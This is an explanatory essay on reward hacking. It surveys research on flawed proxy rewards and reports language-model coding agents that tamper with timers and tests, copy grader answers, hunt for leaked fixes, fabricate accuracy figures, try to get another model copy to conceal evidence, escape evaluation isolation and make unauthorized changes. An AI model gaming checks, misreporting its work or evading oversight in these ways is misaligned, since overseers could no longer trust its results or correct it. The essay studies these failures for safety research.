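In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers work. A designer imagines some ordinary way of behaving, the *base policy*, and chooses a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Hacking occurs if maximizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. A designer can therefore choose a proxy sensibly and still fail, because her assumptions may hold in the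 situations the base policy encounters but not in those a more capable system reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing a system for straying from the base policy can guarantee a minimum improvement. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also mentions this approach.

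### What if the mistake is about the environment?

The designer may also specify the right reward but misunderstand how the environment works. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares the environment's true transition probabilities with a model of them. The model is *exploitable* if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real environment.

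For example, someone who believed the walls in the hide-and-seek simulator were solid would wrongly expect hiders to gain nothing by pushing a ramp into a corner.

Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly, because changing one transition probability affects everything that happens afterwards. The newer paper looks at slight changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, all policies must rank the same in the model as in reality. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, every model that ranks policies differently from the real environment is exploitable, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in the environment.

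The paper finds no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets. Its counterexample is reassuring in one way, though, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly. There is therefore no need for a model that is safe despite getting the ranking wrong, even though no such model exists.

A more practical question is how far ahead a system can plan before the reversals become large. Let δ be the model's largest error, so that δ = 0.01 means that no probability for the next step is off by more than one percentage point. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and call a reversal serious if the model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than ε. A discount factor of γ makes a system look about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Serious reversals are impossible if that number is no larger than the *safe horizon*

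H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If we set ε to 1, the value of one perfect step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,001 |

In the worst case, a system needs a model about a hundred times as accurate to plan ten times as far, but many systems will need a smaller improvement.

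Whether greater capability helps depends on whether the agent's or the designer's model of the environment is wrong. The Doom controllers relied on errors in their own world model and then did badly in the real game. A more capable agent could avoid this by learning a more accurate model. But if the designer's model is wrong, improving the agent doesn't correct it. The agent looks further ahead in the real environment, but its reward is still based on the designer's mistaken assumption about the walls.

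### How often does the true reward fall?

Experiments are needed to measure how often the failures described by the theorems occur. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran tests in small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They blended random pairs of reward functions to create proxies close to or far from the true reward, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure.

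In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3 percent of the time. They call the effect common but not universal, and they found it less severe in agents that give most weight to near-term rewards. They counted any drop, however small, and used random rewards, so we can't infer from this figure how often a reward written by a person would fail.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiment on reward hacking and capability in more realistic tasks. The experiment used simulators of road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, along with the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river. It tested nine flawed proxy rewards, of which some gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a related goal, and one measured it in only part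 of the road network.

The experiments varied capability in four ways: the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The main test was of network size, which varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
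| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | No | No |
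| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent abruptly switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a *phase transition*.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all of them. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

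An example with invented numbers shows why this increased the reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 25 meters per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 28.5, but the passengers in the stopped car never get to work. The designers had assumed that a higher average speed meant shorter commutes, which is true as long as no car stays stopped on the ramp.

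Two of the other failures are more debatable. In the outbreak, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward penalized early restrictions because people may resent them before they see anyone fall ill. With the diabetic patient, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the treatment cost more. Many doctors would prefer this treatment, but Pan and colleagues defined the true reward from the viewpoint of a patient who can't easily afford it.

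Results for the other measures of capability mostly matched those for network size, though Pan and colleagues tested each on only one task. More precise actions in the traffic task left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing in the outbreak task, which gave the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although a larger network had caused no such drop with the same type of flaw.

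Riverraid also provided a case where capability helped. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anyone.

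Pan and colleagues caution that phase transitions come with little warning, so designers can't rely on extrapolating trends from smaller systems. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Each detector had at least one task on which it had less than a 60 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

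### Have later studies found the same thing?

Laidlaw and colleagues returned to the traffic, outbreak and blood-sugar simulators. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when they trained an agent to maximize the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used the same three tasks and again lists cars blocking the ramp as a failure. Both studies tested remedies, so they are evidence that these proxies fail, but not that larger networks exploit them more.

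Two studies have since varied the size of language models, with mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A relatively weak model graded their medical answers against a checklist during training, and a panel of stronger models checked the grades. The panel judged the larger models' answers to be better. But as training went on, the share of newly credited checklist items that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three models.

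*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less under the same reward, though even the model with 32 billion parameters sometimes did. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator showed the opposite pattern.

*SimHack* (2026) describes a tool that partly addresses the lack of warning by predicting, before the full training run, when reward hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates, but the paper recommends it for comparing the risks of different training methods, not as an exact substitute for training.

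### Could a more capable system understand what the designer meant?

A better model of the world should include a better model of people. A system with such a model could infer that nobody wants cars parked on a ramp, and might then do what the designer meant instead of what she wrote. On this view, Pan and colleagues' networks failed because they were good at driving but had no model of commuters.

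*SpecBench* (2026) offers some support. Its coding agents could see one set of tests but not another. Both strong and weak models did well on the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better than the weak ones on the hidden tests. The paper concludes that the strong models were better at working out what the visible tests were for. Even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. A low score on the hidden tests is also ambiguous, because a weak model may have understood the task but been unable to write the program.

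Task difficulty may explain why the findings conflict. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that stopped hacking during training, solved problems honestly for a while and then went back to hacking. When the researchers gave them easier problems, one stayed honest. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise found that cheating began when the true reward had stopped rising or started to fall, and in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) most models hacked more often as the task became harder.

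A more capable system is better at earning reward on a given task without exploits, so it has less to gain from using one. This fits the robot that learned to run. But people tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, where reward is again difficult to earn without exploits. Evidence that larger models hack less on a fixed set of problems therefore doesn't show whether they will hack less on the tasks people actually give them.

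As with the broken vase, a system that can predict people's annoyance may still cause it if doing so increases its reward. To show that capability solves the problem, researchers would need systems that can identify an exploit, could get more reward by using it, and still don't use it after long training on the flawed reward.

If evaluators detect fewer exploits in more capable systems, researchers would also need to determine whether those systems have stopped exploiting the reward or have found exploits that the evaluators don't recognize. Researchers can reduce this doubt by using environments where they can verify each hack. But they can only check for exploits they know about, and designers worry most about assumptions nobody has noticed.

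## Do language-model agents break assumptions in the same way?

A language-model *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and edit code. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, because a computer can check the result without a human judge. The agents exploit unstated assumptions much as the walking robots and the racing boat did. The main difference is that they can often describe the intended task while avoiding it.

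### What a passing test takes for granted

In a typical task, the agent gets a description of a bug in a program and the program's *repository*, a folder with its files and a record of past changes. The agent edits the files. A set of tests then runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its output with the right answers. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends on the assumption that code is correct if it passes the tests. But tests can cover only a small share of the possible inputs. A function that takes two whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 has a million possible inputs, and its tests might try 20 of them. A program that only stored those 20 answers would pass but give wrong answers for nearly all the other inputs.

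The designer also assumes that the agent won't alter the tests or any timer that measures the program's speed. An agent that can edit the program can often edit these too, since they may be files on the same computer. Editing them would be reward tampering, and a coding agent needs no unusual ability to do it because it already edits files as part of its normal work.

The repository must not contain the answer, either. Developers usually make these tasks by finding a bug that somebody has already fixed and rolling the repository back to just before the fix. If they do this carelessly, the fix is still in the record of changes. The *sandbox*, the isolated computer on which the agent works, must also block outside access, or the agent could fetch the answer from elsewhere.

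### A timer that recorded almost nothing

As one of its tests in 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, asked OpenAI's o3 model to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead. In some of these, it made the timer record almost no time, which produced an implausibly high score. OpenAI summarized the results in the system card, or safety report, for o3 and o4-mini. It had trained both models with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

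The score depended on the assumption that the recorded time was the time the operation took. Once o3 could alter the recorded time, it could get a good score without speeding up the operation.

o3 hacked the reward in 21 percent of attempts on this task, but in only about 1 percent across all of METR's tasks. A reward can therefore fail often on one task even when the average rate of hacking is low.

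METR described more cases that year, including models that found leaked solutions and copied the grader's answers, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and setups, not as estimates of how common the behavior is. This caution seems right, given how much o3's rate varied between tasks.

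### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Gui tested what agents do when the repository doesn't contain the answer, using 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui removed all later changes from each repository's record, cut off the network and made the files read-only, so that an agent could only study the code and propose a fix. Nine models attempted each task three times.

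Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The models typically made an honest attempt first and searched when they got stuck. They looked in the repository's history for changes made after the bug, then for deleted material, and then searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none did on two of the easier ones.

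The searches failed because there was nothing to find. In one run, the model GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had since fixed the bug, and it tried to download the fix. After several download attempts failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, was the exception. Its only suspicious search came in a task about a program that failed to build, where Gui considers checking the installed software ordinary engineering.

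Gui thinks the models learned to search during training, in environments that did leak the answer, and that the habit is not a sign of intelligence. This fits how they kept searching even where it gained them nothing. But Gui could not inspect how the companies trained these models, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Some of the searches may also not have gone against a user's wishes. Someone who only wants a working program might be glad to hear that a fix already exists. The search is a problem for someone who wants to train or measure an agent's ability to work out a fix. Gui partly allows for this by counting routine browsing of a repository's history as honest work.

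The effect on measurement, at least, can be large. Gui cites Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, as reporting that one leading model had retrieved most of its successful fixes instead of working them out. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the repository's history and the web.

Gui's sandbox stayed closed, but METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated.

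### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Agents might search for an answer only because they can't solve the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) therefore tested 13 models on tasks with both an honest solution and a shortcut. The agents had to process data and train a small prediction model, trace a fault through a system's logs, speed up a program, or rebuild missing records from scattered files. Their instructions did not mention cheating or evaluation.

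A grading program outside the sandbox recomputed the right answer. Separate rules searched the full log of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

In one run, o3 had to extract certain identification numbers from a 50-megabyte log. It found the grader's list of the numbers and copied it, which took two steps instead of about eight. The answer was correct, but it didn't show that o3 could search a log.

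In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It worked out that the submission checker never opened the model, so it submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with plausible but made-up accuracy figures. The checker relied on the assumption that any reported accuracy would describe a model that existed.

The table shows seven of the 13 models, ordered by the share of tasks they solved. In the hard versions the honest solution took more work, but the available shortcuts were the same.

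| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two Claude models had a cheating rate of 0 percent on standard tasks, but with samples of this size, Thaman can only say that their true rate is probably below 1.3 percent. Thaman also calls all the rates lower bounds, because the rules can miss unfamiliar exploits.

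On the hard tasks, successful honest solutions typically took 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models had higher exploit rates. The increases for the two Claude models were too small to be reliable individually, but the overall pattern was clear.

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with each step using the results of earlier ones. Exploits became much more common when a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agents couldn't see, so they couldn't test their own work. Thaman thinks this uncertainty made shortcuts more attractive.

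When Thaman blocked the shortcuts with stricter checks and less access to files, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, at 82.8 percent compared with 83.2, so the agents had usually not needed the exploits to succeed. The shortcuts mostly saved them work, whereas the boat could not have matched its score by racing.

### Where do the models pick it up?

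The most informative comparison in Thaman's benchmark is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model and therefore the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9 percent and V3's was 0.6 percent, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. R1-Zero's solve rate was only 3.4 percentage points higher, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the gap.

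Thaman warns that this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' training differed in other ways. V3 had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and R1-Zero did not. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit tests, or the example answers may have taught V3 not to.

*Countdown-Code* separates the two kinds of training more cleanly, using small models that anyone can retrain. Its tasks come from an arithmetic game. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, for instance, the model has to combine the numbers to reach the target, as in 3 × 5 + 7. One file contains the problem and another contains the test, and the model can change both. The proxy reward R_proxy is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward R_true is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. The researchers count a hack whenever

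R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0.

Only two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward learned to hack it, and the other six got better at arithmetic. This is encouraging because all eight had an exploit available throughout training.

The researchers then added a common preliminary step, in which the models that had not hacked learned from example solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only the examples that passed the test, but o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2 percent of the remaining 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

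The models still hardly ever hacked after studying these examples, but most of them started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended up hacking in more than 96 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training with one of these models, it hardly hacked at all. The few bad examples therefore very likely caused the hacking.

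The developers of such a dataset would have relied on the first assumption about coding tasks, that a solution is correct if it passes the test. The error then spread from the stronger model's answers to the weaker model's behavior.

The examples of o4-mini's hacks also affected which assumption the models broke. A model that learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone changed the problem to match an answer it could compute, while a model that had seen the examples disabled the test.

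The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the researchers showed the models a few of the tests and hid the rest. Before training on the arithmetic game, 3 percent of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, mostly programs with the expected answers written into them. After training, 38 percent were. Another language model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is probably too large to be explained by labeling errors.

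### An old set of tests, in text

In 2017, before language models could act as agents, researchers published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small game boards for studying unsafe behavior. On some boards, the agent observes one reward while a second, hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the boards to text and tested four language models on them. They told the models the available actions but not the goal.

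One board is a simplified boat race. The agent gets reward for entering squares marked with arrows, which are meant to lead it around a circuit. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off, much like the boat in CoastRunners. It carried on even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps of the circuit.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
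|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

The model that completed laps did better on both measures, so GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even for collecting the observed reward. The same was true of flipping the brick for Popov and colleagues' robot arm.

The results from a board with a supervisor are also hard to interpret. The board offers a short route through a hazardous area and a longer safe one. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 but a hidden reward of 13.39. An agent that was exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the short route only when the supervisor was absent. These models may not have known that the route was off limits.

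Good behavior can be just as misleading when it comes from a misunderstanding. On a board that tests whether an agent resists being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward because it didn't resist, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao checked whether the missing instructions were the problem. They told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had been doing badly in the boat race, to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told. They conclude that the missing instructions aren't the main problem. However, stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, so leaving it unstated mattered for this model.

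Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. Training raised the observed reward but didn't improve the hidden one, and sometimes lowered it. The models could already earn some reward when training began, and they settled on what worked before they discovered a safe alternative. This happened with models of both 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

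Most of the models in Countdown-Code, by contrast, did not start cheating under reinforcement learning, possibly because an honest solution to the arithmetic game earns the full proxy reward, the same as a hack. On some of the boards, cheating earns more observed reward than playing honestly. On one board, the agent waters tomatoes and can also make dry tomatoes look watered. The highest possible observed reward there is about 55, but the highest possible hidden reward is about 15.

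### Capability, reinforcement learning and safety training

The four models that solved the most tasks in Thaman's benchmark had exploit rates of 0, 11.8, 6.8 and 0 percent, so capability, at least as measured by tasks solved, doesn't determine how often a model exploits its reward. Results for small models were also mixed. After learning from o4-mini's examples, most models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hacked far more than the smaller ones, but Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, hardly hacked at all.

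This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks sometimes exploited the same flawed reward more than smaller ones, because Thaman compared finished products from different companies, which differ in much more than capability. A model must be able to carry out an exploit, but its training also affects whether it does.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen an existing tendency to cheat, since the models in Countdown-Code hardly ever hacked before the training began. The evidence that it creates the tendency is weaker. Thaman found that at each of four companies, the models trained mainly to reason by reinforcement learning had higher exploit rates than the company's other models. At OpenAI, for example, the rate was 0.9 percent for GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3. But six of the eight models in Countdown-Code went through reinforcement learning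 without learning to hack.

The evidence for safety training comes mostly from Anthropic's models. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9 percent, while the later and more successful Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0. Gui also says that recent Claude models no longer cheat in the ways users had reported in earlier ones. So a company can make a model more capable while reducing its exploits.

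This could have happened without better safety training. If models learn to look for leaked answers in training environments that leak them, as Gui suspects, Anthropic might have solved much of the problem by fixing the environments. To tell the explanations apart, somebody would have to train the same base model with and without each change. The exploits on Thaman's hard tasks also suggest that whatever keeps these models from exploiting flaws works less well when tasks are hard to do honestly.

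### One model, three measurements

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher detected rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

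METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol designed its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
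|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent if we leave out the attempts where it cheated.

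None of these figures measures how often the model could have succeeded honestly. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which assumes that a model that cheated could not have succeeded honestly. That was usually untrue of the agents in Thaman's benchmark, which did about as well without their shortcuts. Counting cheating as success treats finding a bug in a test as the skill the test was meant to measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

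METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A time horizon is itself a proxy for capability, and is valid only if the model solves the tasks in the expected way. When models cheat this often, the cheating affects the measurement of capability, so evidence about whether capability increases cheating is harder to interpret.

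### Do the models know what the designer wanted?

A language model is trained on text about races and commutes, unlike the agents in CoastRunners and in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations. It may therefore be able to describe what the designer intended when it exploits a reward.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how this ability developed in a language model with 14 billion parameters. They trained the model on programming problems using tests with three known weaknesses, and held back a complete set of tests. By the end of training, the model's pass rate was 86 percent on the flawed tests but 12 percent on the complete ones, where it had peaked at 49 percent.

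The researchers give examples of the model's reasoning about a list-sorting task. Early in training, the model sorted the list. Later, it submitted an object that the test would accept as equal to any answer, and described this as a legitimate solution. Later still, it wrote that it wasn't sure this counted. Near the end of training, it wrote, "This is not solving the problem," but submitted the object anyway because the tests would accept it.

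What a model writes while working may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Beigi and colleagues also questioned it separately. They showed it a solution without the test results and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness in the tests might explain any difference. During training, the model improved first at judging correctness, then at predicting whether the tests would accept a solution, and then at identifying weaknesses in the tests, all before hacking was common.

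They then suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with these three abilities. The model hacked less, and its programming ability stayed largely intact. This suggests that the model was using its knowledge of the gap between the task and the tests to hack, not merely reporting it. But the experiment used weaknesses the researchers had planted, and it doesn't show how often commercial models reason this way.

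In Thaman's benchmark, models that display their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 percent of their exploits. In most of the examples, they seem to defend the shortcut as a practical choice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, justified its invented accuracy figures by saying that it had limited time and should put a valid submission first. A rationale like this shows that the model noticed the shortcut, but the model doesn't admit that the designer would object.

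A designer might be able to use a model's knowledge of her intentions as a remedy, but a model can know her intentions without following them. The same knowledge could also help a model hide what it has done. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would not be enough to rule this out, because the other 28 percent of exploits in Thaman's benchmark came with no stated rationale.

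## Does adding a rule for each broken assumption work?

When a system exploits an unstated assumption, designers usually add a *patch*, which is a penalty, rule or change to the environment meant to prevent the exploit. For example, OpenAI's team penalized hide-and-seek agents for leaving the play area, and a height limit keeps the standard Humanoid upright. These patches stopped the exploits they targeted, but a more capable system may find one they don't cover. Some researchers have therefore looked for one general rule that could replace a long list of patches.

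### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* that if we penalize a system's best option, its next choice will often be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin. When the AI becomes a little smarter, it plans to use cocaine, so they add penalties for every drug on the list of banned substances. It then plans to invent a drug that isn't on the list. They manage to penalize the AI for forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin for it.

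After several more patches, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and seems to work as intended. But it keeps getting smarter until the programmers can no longer edit its goal. It then thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

In symbols, the AI maximizes a goal Uᵢ in round i, and its best available option is Xᵢ. The programmers write a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ, which gives the AI a new goal:

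Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

The AI behaves well until it discovers new options. Its best option is then likely to resemble Xᵢ, because whatever made Xᵢ score highly makes similar options score highly too. Suppose heroin scores 95, cocaine 94, a new drug 93 and telling jokes 40. The penalty lowers heroin to −5, so the AI switches to cocaine. The programmers have to exclude every option that scores above 40 before the AI will tell jokes again.

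In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each player to hold some ships back from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers slowed these swaps from 1982, but Lenat wrote that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One new rule favored a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

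### When can a list of patches be complete?

Yudkowsky expects the problem when three conditions hold. First, the system chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that will find a similar option when one is blocked. Second, the domain is *rich*, meaning that it has too many similar options for the designer to be sure she has described them all. Third, she hasn't been able to specify exactly what she values.

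Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) isn't rich. If we penalize a program for playing in the center, it can't find a square that is almost the center, because there are only eight others and we can check each one.

Chess has far too many positions to check, but a designer can define winning exactly and reward it, so she doesn't need patches to specify which outcomes are good. Patches that forbid particular moves could still fail. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

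### Would anyone build such a system?

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose team trained the robot hand that fooled its judges, agreed with most of the argument but took it as a reason not to build an AI that maximizes an explicitly defined goal. He said that a system that maximizes X, with an improvised penalty for some bad ways of getting X, looked "totally doomed". He expected reasonable designers to work on other designs, or at least on ones whose flaws were harder to see.

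Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced AI systems will search a rich domain for the highest-scoring option. Yudkowsky thought the systems would. He guessed that Christiano would point to *approval agents*, which choose the action their overseer would approve of most, as an exception, but he was willing to bet that these agents would turn out to do the same kind of search once somebody worked out the details.

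Developers have since built systems much like the ones Christiano thought nobody would build, at least for narrow tasks. They train coding agents to maximize a score from tests and block exploits as they find them. But they aren't trying to write down everything people value, and his objection applies more strongly to a goal as broad as human happiness.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching. They built 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. A language model proposed strategies, and a second model worked out their consequences and scored them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written patch to the rules. Any later strategy that broke a patch received no reward.

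Thirty-two of the systems were based on real regulations, with the amendments that closed known loopholes removed. The model rediscovered about 61 percent of those loopholes without being told to look for any. Patching did not end the search, because each new patch redirected the model towards subtler loopholes.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts this for a rich domain. However, Liu and colleagues gave a larger reward to strategies that beat the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep looking. A language model simulated the consequences, so some of these strategies might not work in reality.

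### Learning one rule from many patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed that a system could learn from the rules added to correct it. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its designers add a rule against breaking white vases, but the robot then breaks a blue one and, after another rule, a red one. The robot could consider the rules together, infer what they are meant to prevent, and conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all.

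Armstrong hopes that a varied enough list of patches would let a system infer rules that look quite different from any on the list, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He leaves open how many patches this would take and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

Whether the system infers the right rule may depend on which rule is simpler. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors, so a system that prefers simple explanations would probably infer that rule. But a commenter on the proposal pointed out that this preference can also lead the system to the wrong explanation. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" is simpler than any account of what those people value.

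Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about learning from examples. "Poisonous" is a single word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated. He doubts that people could label a set of examples that captures everything they mean by "not like that."

Language models have weakened this objection, but knowing how people use a word isn't enough to write a complete rule. Liu and colleagues also had language models write the patches, which often blocked only the obvious exploits and left the underlying weakness in place.

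### Can a penalty cover every side effect?

Arbital recommends limiting an AI to kinds of action that people have approved, instead of letting it do anything they haven't banned. But someone still has to list the approved actions. Another approach is to penalize the AI for changing anything it wasn't asked to change, so the designer only has to describe the task.

Such a rule is still needed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of even the runs that achieved the user's goal.

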